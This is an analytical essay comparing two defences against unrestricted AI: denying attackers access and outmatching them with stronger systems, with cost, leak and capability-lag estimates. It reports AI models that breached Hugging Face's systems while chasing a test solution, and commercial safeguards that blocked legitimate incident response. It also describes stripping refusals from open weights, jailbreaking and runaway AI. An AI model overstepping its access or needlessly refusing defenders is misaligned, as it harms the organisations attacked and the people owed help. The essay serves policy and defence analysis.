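# Denying attackers unrestricted AI versus outmatching them in capability

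## Two ways to defend against AI that nobody has restricted

Denial and outmatching are two strategies for protecting a society against *unrestricted AI*. An AI system is unrestricted if it is capable and will pursue harmful goals or obey harmful orders because it has no effective safeguards or someone removed them. Denial means preventing attackers from building or obtaining such a system. Outmatching means using more capable or better-placed AI to defeat the system once attackers have it. A government can combine the two strategies, and people who work on AI policy disagree about how much to rely on each.

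A gang of half a dozen extortionists could do serious harm with a model that can break into hospital networks more or less unaided. In November 2026, doctors at the University Hospital of Guadeloupe postponed surgeries, suspended some cancer treatments and went back to pen and paper after a suspected attack with ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays (Antoniuk, *Suspected ransomware attack disrupts cancer treatments, surgeries at Guadeloupe hospital*, 2026). Such attacks don't require AI, but AI reduces the skill and labour involved, and criminals have started to use it. In July 2026, Sysdig, a security company, reported what it described as the first real ransomware attack to run entirely without human help (Fortune, *Hugging Face turns to Chinese open source AI*, 2026). In November, Baciu's *3AM Hits European Schools* described an extortion campaign in which the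 work was split between a person at a keyboard and an AI agent, a program that carries out long tasks by itself.

A society could stop the gang at two points. Denial works before the gang has the model, when it cannot afford to make one, cannot steal one, and finds that every model it can rent refuses to help. If the gang does attack, the hospital can outmatch it with a better AI system of its own, which either found and closed the security holes last month or detects the intruder within minutes and shuts it out.

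### What an attacker has to get hold of

A modern AI model is a very long list of numbers, called *weights*, which developers adjust during training until the model performs well. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power, or *compute*, can run the model and also alter it. Compute comes mainly from specialised chips in large data centres. The most capable models at a given time make up the *frontier*. Developing a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment that more than thirty countries and international organisations helped to guide.

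A *safeguard* is any measure meant to keep a system from causing harm. Some safeguards are built into the model's weights, such as training it to refuse requests for help with a break-in. Others operate around the model, such as filters on its inputs and outputs, identity checks on customers, and staff who close suspicious accounts. A company can use both kinds if it keeps its weights private and sells access over the internet. If it instead publishes an *open-weight* model, one whose weights anyone may download, it gives up the safeguards around the model, and people who download the weights can edit the refusals trained into them.

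In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) call open release one-directional, since a developer can always publish a private model but can never recall a published one. Their account deserves some weight because it comes partly from a company with an interest in open release. Z.AI, a Chinese company that publishes open-weight models itself, wrote the framework with the safety organisation Concordia AI.

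An attacker who wants an unrestricted system therefore has three routes to one.

- **Train it.** The attacker buys or rents chips, gathers data and builds a model with no safeguards in it. At frontier prices this is open to states and large companies, and certainly not to the gang.
- **Copy or steal it.** The attacker breaks into a developer's computers, or bribes or persuades an employee, and leaves with the weights. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025, though they also cite research suggesting that AI data centres may not withstand the best-resourced intruders. A weaker form of copying is *distillation*, in which someone trains a new model on the outputs of a stronger one and so captures part of its ability without ever touching its weights.
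- **Strip an open one.** The attacker downloads an open-weight model and trains the refusals out of it.

Stripping a model of its safety training is the easy route. According to Tse and colleagues, a small number of harmful training examples can undo that training, and an attacker can get those examples by prompting the safe model in the right way. Tse and colleagues sort users into four levels by resources, from ordinary people with off-the-shelf tools to organisations as well equipped as a developer. They point out that one skilled team can strip a model and publish the result for everyone at lower levels to download.

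They also observe that serving and modifying the very largest open models takes substantial compute and expertise, which for now concentrates the risk among well-resourced actors. The two observations are in tension. Once somebody else has removed a model's restrictions, the gang's main remaining obstacle is the price of running it, and the gang can rent machines like anybody else. That price is a real obstacle for a teenager, but it seems a fairly small one for a gang with income from ransoms.

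### Denial and its three instruments

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) gives the fullest statement of denial as a policy. It borrows the word "nonproliferation" from efforts to stop the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, and proposes three instruments.

*Compute security* means knowing where the advanced chips are and keeping them from smugglers. It is modelled on controls for enriched uranium. Sellers would need licences, inspectors would check the chips' locations against records, and the chips might report where they are and shut down in the wrong country. *Information security* means protecting weights and research ideas from hackers, spies and disloyal staff. The third instrument is safeguards on the models that the public can use, such as refusal training, filters and identity checks. Hendrycks and colleagues call this "AI security",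 but the policy researcher Helen Toner uses a clearer name, "AI safeguards", in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*.

Each defence mainly addresses one route to unrestricted AI. Compute security obstructs training and, to some degree, running a model that somebody else made. Information security obstructs theft. AI safeguards address attackers who have no model of their own and try to use a restricted one, usually by *jailbreaking* it, which means wording requests to get round its refusals. How well safeguards work is disputed. Hendrycks and colleagues thought in 2025 that they could be fairly robust, and cited systems that had withstood tens of thousands of attempts before one succeeded. A year later, Bengio and colleagues found that attackers still succeeded at a high rate. Even after a successful jailbreak, the company still has the model and can close the attacker's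 account, but the attacker then moves on to another company. Kyle Chan, in *AI risks from non-state actors*, calls this search for the least restricted system "safety arbitrage" and proposes common American and Chinese guidelines to prevent it.

Stripping an open model fits badly into this scheme, because after release the developer can no longer guard the weights, and the safeguards are what the attacker removes. Before release, the developer can filter dangerous material out of the training data. Tse and colleagues argue that nobody can switch back on a capability the model never learned. They call filtering one of the most durable defences, though an attacker can still give the model the missing information while it runs. The developer can also hold the weights back. Hendrycks and colleagues want an international agreement against publishing any model with the skill of an expert virologist.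 Z.AI took a milder approach with its GLM-5.3 model. It first had vetted security partners test the model, then gave customers access over the internet, and finally published the weights. A staged release like this delays public access to the weights, but anyone can eventually download them.

To deny attackers unrestricted AI, the defender has to close every route to it at every developer able to build the relevant capability, while the attacker needs only one open route.

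### Outmatching, and why resilience is something else

Outmatching means giving the hospital a more capable model than the one the gang will have. If companies and governments that want to protect hospitals have the best systems, and criminals have only last year's, the defender should usually win. Toner has heard a version of this argument from people who would use a GPT-6-level defence against GPT-5-level hacking. She thinks it can work to some extent in some cases.

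Hendrycks and colleagues are more doubtful, because outmatching an attacker in capability does not by itself get software fixed. A better AI system would find vulnerabilities faster, but patching them would face the same delays. Power grids and water systems run old programs that their operators cannot take offline to repair, sometimes for years, and in some cases the firm that wrote the program no longer exists. Hospitals plausibly have the same problem, since their scanners and monitors must stay on. An attacker needs only one vulnerability that the defender missed.

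*Resilience* is a society's capacity to avoid, withstand and recover from attacks that use capabilities already widespread. It need not involve AI, though people often confuse it with outmatching. Against cyberattacks, Bengio and colleagues list measures such as extra login checks, networks split into compartments to contain infections, and offline backups from which a victim can rebuild its systems without paying a ransom, none of which requires AI. The equivalents against engineered diseases are stockpiles of protective equipment and vaccines, and screening of orders for synthetic DNA. Toner similarly writes that defence can be much broader than "using good AI to defeat bad AI". She would use the interval before a new capability spreads, which she calls an adaptation buffer, for preparations of every sort.

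Outmatching requires the defender to stay ahead of the attacker or keep some advantage of position, such as full access to its own network. Resilience does not require this, so offline backups are worth having even if the attacker's AI is much better. But backups do not stop the gang from breaking in, or take back the patient records it has already copied. Bengio and colleagues concede that there is little concrete evidence yet about how well most resilience measures perform against AI in particular.

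### What is at stake for AI that accepts limits

The choice between the strategies affects the *restricted aligned AI*, a system that serves its legitimate operators and accepts limits on what it may do, even when they make it less effective. Such a system might refuse to write attack code, or wait for human approval before it accesses another machine. These limits don't put the system at a disadvantage if denial works, because it never faces an opponent without them. If denial fails, it has to fight such an opponent, and any refusal or pause could become a handicap.

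A small version of that contest took place in July 2026, when Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, found that an intruder in its internal systems had reached some of its datasets and several credentials. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributed the entire intrusion to an autonomous AI agent and reported that the company had used AI of its own to detect and analyse it. The defenders had first tried leading commercial models. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) reported that those models' safeguards blocked the work because analysing malicious software looks very much like writing it. The Stack quoted the company's complaint about guardrails "which cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker". Hugging Face's staff then downloaded GLM-5.2, an earlier open-weight model from Z.AI, and ran it on their own machines to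 go through more than 17,000 log entries that the intruder had left behind.

This doesn't seem to prove that restricted AI loses to unrestricted AI. Hugging Face did catch the intruder, and as far as one can tell, the restrictions only slowed it down. The problem also looks fixable without abolishing the limits. Hendrycks and colleagues would already let a company lift some safeguards for customers whose identity it has checked, and a security team in the middle of an incident is an excellent candidate. But the case also raises a problem for denial, because the defenders relied on a capable model that anyone could download and run without restrictions, which is the kind of thing a strict policy of denial would keep off the internet.

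### Small groups, states, and AI acting on its own

How the two strategies compare depends heavily on who is attacking. Hendrycks and colleagues usefully distinguish between rival states, "rogue actors" and AI systems that have escaped control.

Denial is best suited to small groups. Chan lists individuals, criminal organisations and terrorist networks, all of which could use AI to do things they used to lack the people or knowledge for. They cannot pay for a frontier training run, and good security should keep most of them from stealing a developer's weights, so they depend on models that others release or leak, or whose safeguards others remove. Denying them access is easy as long as everyone with such models is careful, but very hard once a model is published, because there are a great many of these groups and all of them can download it. Outmatching also has decent prospects, because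 these groups will usually have older models than the best-equipped defenders, though a provincial hospital may not be among those defenders.

Unlike a small group, a large state can train its own advanced models, and it can also steal them. Hendrycks and colleagues consider security that would hold against a superpower implausible. They argue that it would take years and would drive out the foreign researchers on whom American companies depend (at most of these companies, Chinese nationals make up a double-digit percentage of the research staff). They therefore propose denying AI to terrorists and small pariah states, and deterring great powers through the threat of sabotaging each other's most dangerous projects. Chip controls may still slow a rival state down. Outmatching one means staying ahead of an opponent that has comparable talent and money and is trying to do the same. Qi Haotian,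 replying to Chan in the same collection, notes that models, datasets, skilled people and cloud services all move between states and small groups. If a company in one country publishes its model's weights, small groups in every other country can use them.

An AI acting on its own fits neither strategy well, and the Hugging Face intruder turned out to be one. OpenAI announced within days that its own models were responsible, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model. According to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), the company had reduced the models' safeguards to test their hacking ability, and the models went to "extreme lengths" to get the test's solution. Export controls and protection against theft could not help, because the models belonged to their lawful developer and no attacker had built, bought or stolen them.

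Against a runaway AI, denial can mean containing the system inside the laboratory by cutting it off from the internet, monitoring it, and keeping its safeguards on. Hendrycks and colleagues also class these measures as AI security. If the system escapes, chip controls might help, since it would need hardware to run copies of itself. Outmatching it requires a defending AI that does not share its fault, and a developer that builds ever stronger systems to stay ahead is also building more systems that could escape. Toner is optimistic about adapting to criminal use of AI, but she explicitly excludes runaway AI from her argument. She writes that societies have long experience with the misuse of new tools but none with machines more capable than themselves.

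For each kind of attacker and each dangerous capability, the evidence therefore has to show how likely it is that every route to the capability will stay closed, for how long, and what the defender will have ready when one opens.

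## What it takes for denial to be reliable

A claim that denial is 90% reliable means little unless it specifies how long denial will hold, against whom, and what happens if it fails once. The same policy can do well on one of these dimensions of reliability and badly on another.

*Duration* is how long attackers go without the capability. A two-year delay is long enough if the goal was to give hospitals the eighteen months they needed to get ready, but not if a government meant to keep the capability from attackers permanently.

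*Coverage* is the range of attackers who are denied unrestricted AI. Toner considers export controls on chips useless for stopping someone from setting up eight processors in a basement, but much more realistic for limiting how many organisations can build a frontier computing cluster, which may contain hundreds of thousands of leading chips.

*Failure tolerance* is whether denial still works after something has gone wrong. If the aim is to keep a rival's computing power well below one's own, one smuggled shipment does little harm. But a single stolen copy may defeat an effort to keep every terrorist away from a model that can guide a novice through making a pathogen, since thieves can copy it again. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar split over misaligned AI. If one bad system is enough for a catastrophe, the risk depends on the worst system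 that anyone can get hold of. The average matters instead when defence adds up across many well-behaved systems, and wide access may then even protect people.

*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) sorts fifteen ways governments could lose the ability to restrain AI by how hard each would be to reverse. Governments could recover from a state's refusal to admit inspectors, or from tampering with the devices that monitor chips. Barnett rates the training of a catastrophically dangerous model as almost impossible to reverse, partly because even an honest government could not prove to its rivals that it had deleted every copy.

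### Why a fixed target gets harder to hold

Toner's case against long-term denial depends on distinguishing two kinds of policy target. A *frontier target* concerns only the most advanced systems of the day. Reaching the frontier gets more expensive every year, so the number of organisations to watch stays small. A *fixed-capability target* is a set level of ability, such as being able to help a novice hack the US power grid. Once somebody has reached that level, the cost of reaching it again falls quickly, so a government has to watch more and more people.

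She asks the reader to imagine that the amount of uranium needed for a small nuclear weapon kept shrinking. At first, inspectors would only have to watch large stocks and enrichment plants. Eventually they would have to suspect anyone with a big enough plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. Nuclear technology did not develop this way, but she argues that AI does, and that the misuse that worries people most (engineered diseases, attacks on infrastructure) requires a fixed level of ability rather than the newest model.

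Fogelson and colleagues give a mathematical version of this argument. They compare a frontier developer, whose spending on compute grows exponentially, with a developer on a flat budget. Both get better chips and better algorithms over time, so the *effective compute* of both grows, by a factor of *b* each year for the frontier developer and a smaller factor *a* for the other. If P(C) is the performance that effective compute C buys, and both start from C₀, the gap between them after *t* years is

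P(bᵗC₀) − P(aᵗC₀), with b > a > 1.

If performance has a ceiling, this gap eventually shrinks to zero because both developers approach the ceiling. If there is no ceiling, the gap closes only if performance grows extremely slowly with compute C (more slowly than log log C). Chess illustrates both cases. A cheap smartphone can now beat the world champion, so a bigger computer adds nothing against human players, but a stronger chess engine still beats a weaker one.

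For a danger that arises once a model crosses some threshold, restrictions on compute work "as a delay rather than a permanent ceiling". Fogelson and colleagues add that not every danger has such a threshold. More capability may always help an attacker hit more targets, attack faster and adapt to active defenders. This complicates Toner's treatment of hacking as a fixed-capability problem. She seems right about a water utility with unpatched old software, which is in the position of the human chess player. She seems less right about a bank whose own AI is responding to the intruder, where a lead in capability might stay valuable indefinitely. The convergence may also take a long time, and the gap can widen before it closes.

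One reply to Toner is that governments could try to stop the cost from falling, an option Barnett takes seriously. In the regime that *The Closing Window* analyses, states ban training runs above a certain amount of compute and have to lower the limit as algorithms improve. If a single consumer graphics chip were ever enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model, the limit would be useless. So governments that wanted to restrain AI for more than a few months would probably have to restrict some research as well, for example by keeping track of researchers and interviewing them regularly. Toner's argument therefore holds for a world in which AI research continues more or less freely. Stopping that research is conceivable, but it would require surveillance that few governments have shown any wish to carry out.

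### How fast the cost falls

Suppose that a capability costs C to create today, that an attacker can spend B, and that the cost falls by a factor of *k* every year. The attacker can afford it after

t = ln(C/B) / ln(k) years.

If a capability costs $1 billion and an attacker has $1 million, the wait is about 6.3 years when *k* is 3 and 3 years when *k* is 10. Raising the starting price to $10 billion adds only 2.1 years at *k* = 3 and one year at *k* = 10. For comparison, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, although that presumably covers far more than one training run.

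So a lot depends on *k*, and nobody knows it well. The usual method is to pick a level of capability, find successive models that reached it with less and less training compute, and measure the slope. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) includes a direct check of this kind. Developers rarely disclose their training compute, so each slope is based on only a handful of points. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, an opinionated survey of the estimates, mentions one pair of models, released a month apart, that taken literally implied an improvement of 5¹² times a year. The survey's best guess is 10 times a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50, and it warns that the answer might be different on another day.

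Published estimates give the attacker in the example very different waits:

| Source | Yearly fall in training compute for a fixed capability | Years from $1 billion to $1 million |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, from small-scale experiments | 2.2× | 8.6 |
| Bengio and colleagues, citing a 2024 study | 2× to 6× | 10.0 to 3.9 |
| Epoch AI, best guess | 10× (2× to 50×) | 3.0 (10.0 to 1.8) |
| *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* | 60× | 1.7 |

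The 60× figure is for *catch-up* progress, meaning how much less compute a developer needs each year to match what somebody else has already done. This is the relevant measure for most attackers, who can learn from published methods and distil stronger models. In an early case that Epoch AI describes, distillation preserved 97% of a model's ability for 3% of the original training compute. But the figure is a subjectively weighted average, and a commenter on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* thought, for several reasons, that it was too high, though they also thought 3× was too low.

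There is a reason to expect a smaller *k* for poor attackers. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the progress between 2017 and 2023 to two innovations that help developers more when they have more compute. One was the *transformer*, the network design behind today's language models. According to Epoch AI, the transformer's advantage over an older design grew from 6.3× to 26× in small experiments as training compute rose thirtyfold. A gang with a small budget would gain less from such an innovation than OpenAI does. The 2.2× in the table is extrapolated from these experiments across five orders of magnitude, which is a long way to extrapolate from any experiment. It also leaves out improvements made after the main training run.

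The newest evidence points indirectly towards a higher *k*. In November 2026 OpenAI published the *pretraining loss* of 13 of its models, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) calculates that this loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. Bigger training runs can lower loss as well as better methods, so this ratio is not an estimate of *k*. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), by a forum user, explains the jump as mostly catching up, with two years of delayed research arriving at once just as OpenAI started to scale up its pretraining again. But Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) quotes a researcher at the evaluation organisation METR, speaking personally, who thinks that gains in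 compute efficiency account for a very large part of the recent acceleration in AI research. If so, the older estimates are probably too low, at least for progress at the frontier. Attackers benefit only once the new methods spread, and companies keep many of them secret.

All of these figures measure compute, so they leave out falling chip prices, which further shorten the attacker's wait. The figures also cover only training, which an attacker who already has a copy of the model can skip. Barnett notes that a model trained on 10,000 or 100,000 chips may run on a few. Running costs are falling too. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of a given benchmark score falls by a factor of about 5 to 10 each year.

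*Small models, big threats* (Puri, 2026) simulated the computing needs of disinformation, phishing, voice-cloning and deepfake campaigns modelled on real cases. Ten older data-centre chips, which together cost a few thousand dollars second-hand, could handle even the upper estimates. These crimes are much easier for an AI than hacking a hospital without human help, and Puri concedes that nobody has fully proved that such small models can carry them out. A bigger problem for denial is that common business and academic uses of AI, such as predicting protein structures or training a recommendation system, needed more compute than any of the harmful campaigns, so a limit low enough to stop the campaigns would also block these legitimate uses.

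A capability can also reach attackers without any new training run or theft. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains*, describe how released models improve when users give them more computing time, better tools, or *scaffolds*, which are programs that organise a model's work. With one new technique for using more computation on each answer, a small Qwen model performed about as well as larger reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3-mini. Once people know how to build a good scaffold, that knowledge spreads freely. The cost of the capability then drops suddenly rather than gradually, and on the same day for everyone who has already downloaded the model.

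### How soon something leaks

The cost calculation assumes that attackers have to wait until they can afford to make the capability themselves. They may get it sooner if one of its holders loses control of the weights or publishes them. If there are *n* holders, and each has a probability *p* of a leak in any year, independently of the others, denial survives for *t* years with probability

(1 − p)ⁿᵗ.

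As another hypothetical example, if five holders each had a 10% chance of a leak every year, denial would have only a 7% chance of lasting five years. If each had a 1% yearly chance, denial would have a 78% chance of lasting that long. To raise this to 90%, each holder would have to keep its yearly risk to about 0.4%, or one leak in roughly 240 years.

The formula is crude in at least two ways. Leaks may not be independent, because the holders use much of the same software and a single flaw could expose all of them. For a given *p*, this makes the chance of no leak at all somewhat higher than the formula gives, since leaks would tend to happen together. A more serious problem is that *n* won't stay at five. As the cost of a fixed capability falls, more companies can build it, and it could leak from any of them. If the number of holders starts at five and doubles every year, the 78% chance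 of no leak falls to about 21%, even if each holder's security stays the same.

### Using the delay

Some opponents of denial, many of them in the open-source community, argue that nobody should restrict access because doing so would be draconian and wouldn't work, and stop there. Toner agrees with much of this but replies that it does nothing about the original problem. If AI is going to help people carry out catastrophic attacks, the failure of one solution is a reason to look for another.

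Her alternative starts from the fact that denial nearly always works for a while. The *adaptation buffer* for a capability is the time between when defenders can clearly foresee it and when attackers can get it. Temporary denial passes the test if this buffer is longer than defenders need to prepare. Toner suggests using it, for instance, to teach infrastructure operators what sort of attacks to expect, or to build the newest models into widely used security software before attackers have anything similar. She calls these suggestions sketches because she is not an expert in cybersecurity or biosecurity.

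Suppose hospitals need four years to replace their most vulnerable software. In the $1 billion example, they finish with more than two years to spare if *k* is 3, but a year too late if *k* is 10. Even at *k* = 3, a leak could end the buffer early. With five holders and a 10% yearly risk of a leak at each, the chance of going four years without a leak is 12%. If the yearly risk is 1%, the chance is 82%.

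Toner favours both ways of lengthening the buffer. The first is to delay attackers' access to the capability, so she supports limited denial, including the current practice of keeping the newest models private for a time. The second is to predict the capability earlier. She points to trials in which AI companies measure how much their models help people make biological weapons, and when she wrote, she thought the buffer for novices making known pathogens had already begun. In the hospital example, a year's delay or a year's extra warning would be just enough at *k* = 10.

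Toner doesn't promise this will work. If several new threats arrive within a few years, along with economic upheaval and AI systems that might escape control, she writes, "I don't particularly like our chances". Even a single threat could arrive before the defenses do, if infrastructure turns out to be very hard to repair or somebody finds a trick that makes already available models much better at hacking. She also leaves AI takeover out of her argument.

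That exclusion explains much of the disagreement. When Toner presses people who call for nonproliferation, she often finds that they worry about takeover at least as much as about terrorists, and that they expect AI to advance so fast that denial would only have to last a short time. They want to delay open releases by a year or two and stop China from stealing American models, which she doesn't much object to. She does object to indefinite denial as an answer to misuse, which she reads Hendrycks and colleagues as proposing.

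### When denial and defence can both fail

A simple model shows how much preparation is worth. Let R be the probability that denial holds over the period in question, and D the probability that defence succeeds if denial does not hold. The probability that both fail is

(1 − R)(1 − D).

Each percentage point added to D lowers the chance of joint failure by (1 − R) points, so preparation helps most when R is low. If R is 20%, raising D from 50% to 70% cuts the chance of joint failure from 40% to 24%. If R is 95%, the same improvement cuts it from 2.5% to 1.5%. Even that one-point reduction may be well worthwhile when the harm is a pandemic. But a government that believes R is 95% will see little reason to prepare, and if R is actually 20%, it will have forgone a 16-point reduction while believing it was forgoing one point.

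The model is only as good as its estimate of D, which has to describe the cases where denial has already failed. R and D may depend on each other in two ways.

The chance that denial holds (R) and the chance that defences are ready (D) may rise and fall together. Fast progress makes denial fail early and also leaves defenders less time, so defences are disproportionately likely to be unready when a society needs them. Suppose that progress is equally likely to be slow, with R and D both at 80%, or fast, with both at 20%. Each averages 50%, and multiplying the averages would give a 25% chance that both fail, but the true chance is 34%.

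They may also conflict. A policy that keeps capable models from attackers can keep them from defenders too, as Hugging Face might have found in July 2026 if its staff had had no open-weight model to download. Suppose a stricter policy raises R from 50% to 70% but lowers D from 60% to 30% by taking tools away from hospitals and small security teams. The chance that both fail then rises from 20% to 21%, so the society is slightly less safe despite the stricter policy.

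## How long freely available models stay behind the leaders

Attackers who can't train or steal a frontier model have to wait until someone publishes a model that is good enough. The *lag* is the time between when a capability first appears at the frontier and when it appears in a model attackers can obtain. Most estimates put the lag for open-weight models between three and ten months, depending on the tasks and the method.

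### How to measure a lag

Researchers compare models on *benchmarks*, which are fixed sets of test tasks. A single benchmark is a poor yardstick over several years, because sooner or later every good model gets nearly everything right. Epoch AI therefore combines many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In May 2026 it used the index to compare open-weight models with *closed* ones, whose developers keep the weights private. For every day from 1 January to 28 May, its researchers did three things:

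1. They picked the open-weight model with the highest score so far.
2. They went back through the record of leading models to the last date on which the leader was not significantly better than that open model.
3. They counted the days since then.

The lag is the average of those counts.

Kimi K2.6, which the Chinese company Moonshot released on 20 April 2026, scored 151.6. OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, scored 150.0, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro, from 18 November 2025, scored 153.5. Going by these three scores alone, Kimi K2.6 had overtaken GPT-5 but not Gemini 3 Pro, so on its release day it was five months behind, counting from Gemini 3 Pro's release. The lag then grows by one day every day until a better open model appears. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) found that a later model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November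 and 93 days behind by 3 December, although the model had not changed.

The word "significantly" in the second step matters because each score is an estimate from a limited number of tests, so a gap of two points may be noise. Epoch AI accounts for this by *bootstrapping*. It draws a random sample from all the benchmark results, in which some results appear more than once and others not at all, recalculates every model's score, and repeats this many times. If the open model beats the closed one in at least 5% of the samples, Epoch AI treats it as having caught up. This rule favors open models, and by it Kimi K2.6 might well count as level with Gemini 3 Pro.

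With this rule, the average lag was four months. It rose to six months when Epoch AI required the open model's score to be strictly higher. On average, the best open model was 8 points behind (90% interval 7 to 11), roughly the distance from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5. Epoch AI also found that the frontier had gained about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that pace, 8 points take nearly seven months, so six months seems closer to how long open developers need to match a closed model. Four months is the safer assumption for a hospital that wants to be ready before attackers might have caught up.

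An earlier measurement by Epoch AI, covering January 2023 to October 2025, put the average lag at 3.5 months, with a 90% interval of 1.1 to 5.3. Because that interval is wide and the method was slightly different, the later estimate of four months is only weak evidence that the lag has grown. The lag also varied widely between models. DeepSeek-V2 needed about 14 months to catch up with GPT-4, while Meta's open Llama 3.1 405B was level with the best closed model for seven weeks in the summer of 2024, until OpenAI released o1-mini. Raschka, who uses a different index, puts the same Llama model 71 days behind at its release.

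Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gets a similar answer from a different kind of data, the length of the tasks that models can complete. METR estimates how long a task can be, in human working time, before a model fails half the time. Mozilla's fit to METR's data gives a lag of 4.4 months. Since the task length for closed models doubled every 5.5 months, they could at any moment handle tasks about

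2^(4.4/5.5) ≈ 1.74

times as long as open models could. Mozilla campaigns for open models and has a reason to prefer a short lag, but its figure is very close to Epoch AI's.

### The lag in hacking ability

For a hospital, the lag in hacking ability matters more than the lag in general ability. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published its first comparison of open and closed models' hacking ability, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* It puts two open models, Z.AI's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, 4 to 7 months behind the frontier. In AISI's internal tests of open models released between January and September 2025, the lag was 6 to 10 months.

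AISI gave the models two kinds of test. One was a set of 70 narrow tasks, each testing a particular skill, such as finding a vulnerability or working out what a program does without its source code. Eighteen require only a general technical background, while eight would normally take someone with at least ten years' experience in security. Each model had five attempts at each task. At every level of difficulty, GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, both released in February. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

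The other test was a set of simulated company networks in which the model had to carry out a whole attack by itself. One of them, "The Last Ones", has about 20 machines and 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to finish it. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. It got about as far as Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. AISI regards this as weaker evidence because it has fewer networks than narrow tasks and cannot tell whether a model stalls because it lacks hacking skill or because it loses track of a long task. The simulated networks also have no defenders.

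The open models were much cheaper to run. At the developers' list prices, one long attempt to attack a network cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could make about 70 attempts with V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus, though each would get less far. On narrow tasks that Opus 4.5 and V4-Pro both always solved, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and V4-Pro $0.28. V4-Pro sometimes declined a task, but this hardly hindered AISI, which asked again.

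The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) examined GLM-5.2 in the same month and likewise found its hacking ability similar to that of Opus 4.6, a lag of four months (*Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2*, 2026). CAISI rated its overall ability as similar to that of GPT-5.2 from December 2025, a lag of six months.

AISI had warned that its result did not predict whether open models would reproduce the latest jump at the frontier, which came in April 2026 with Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. By October, open models had nearly matched that jump. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, put the new leading open model, GLM-5.3, level with the closed models of six to seven months earlier. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that GLM-5.3 scored 160 on a cybersecurity version of Epoch AI's index, between GPT-5.4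 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). Mythos Preview scored 165, and the leading models in October scored 171. Some of these scores rest on only a few tests. The lag looks longer than AISI's estimate partly because AISI compared release dates, whereas Epoch AI counted back from October, when GLM-5.3 had already been out for some weeks.

A model's lag in general ability can be a poor guide to its lag in hacking. By Raschka's count, Kimi K3 was only 95 days behind the leaders at its release. But Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, reported that the model scored 32.2% in a joint British and American government test of hacking ability, while top US models averaged 76.2%. A government that watched only the general indexes would have overestimated how much the model could help a ransomware gang.

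### Why the estimates differ

Estimates of the lag differ in large part because developers can see some tests beforehand. Public questions can leak into training data, and developers can practise on similar tasks until the score goes up. An analysis of 17 benchmarks measured this effect. For each benchmark, it set score thresholds, usually five percentage points apart, and measured the time between the first closed model crossing each one and the first open model doing so. Open models were 4 to 6 months behind on the nine public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months behind on the eight private ones.

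CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 show a similar pattern. SWE-Bench Verified is a public set of real software bugs to fix. PortBench is a private test that CAISI wrote, in which a model must rewrite a program in another programming language.

| Test (percentage score) | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Verified (public) | 75.3 | 87.1 | 81.0 | 89.6 |
| PortBench (non-public) | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |

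GLM-5.2 trails GPT-5.5 by about 6 points on the public test and 36 on the private one, PortBench. Z.AI had ranked its model between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 on coding, but CAISI found it significantly weaker on PortBench than even the older Opus 4.6. Practice on public tests probably doesn't fully explain the difference, because the two tests measure different skills and Opus 4.8 also does far worse against GPT-5.5 on PortBench than on the public test.

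Private benchmarks can overstate the lag. Testers who want to keep their questions secret often run Chinese open models through other hosting companies, and a badly configured host can make a model look worse than it is. Closed developers also had access to some of the "private" questions, which would raise their models' scores. Even so, the private figure seems the better guide to unfamiliar work, because a real system such as a hospital's network is not in any benchmark, and closed developers can learn how real tasks go wrong from more paying customers.

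The lag also depends on the length of the task. The lag AISI measured grew from four months on narrow tasks to nearly seven on whole attacks, and GLM-5.3 also did better on narrow tasks. It beat leading American models at finding known vulnerabilities, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), but completed only 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks in tests described in AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). The shorter lag applies to gangs with a competent hacker, who can combine the AI's narrow skills by hand, while gangs that need the AI to do everything have to wait longer.

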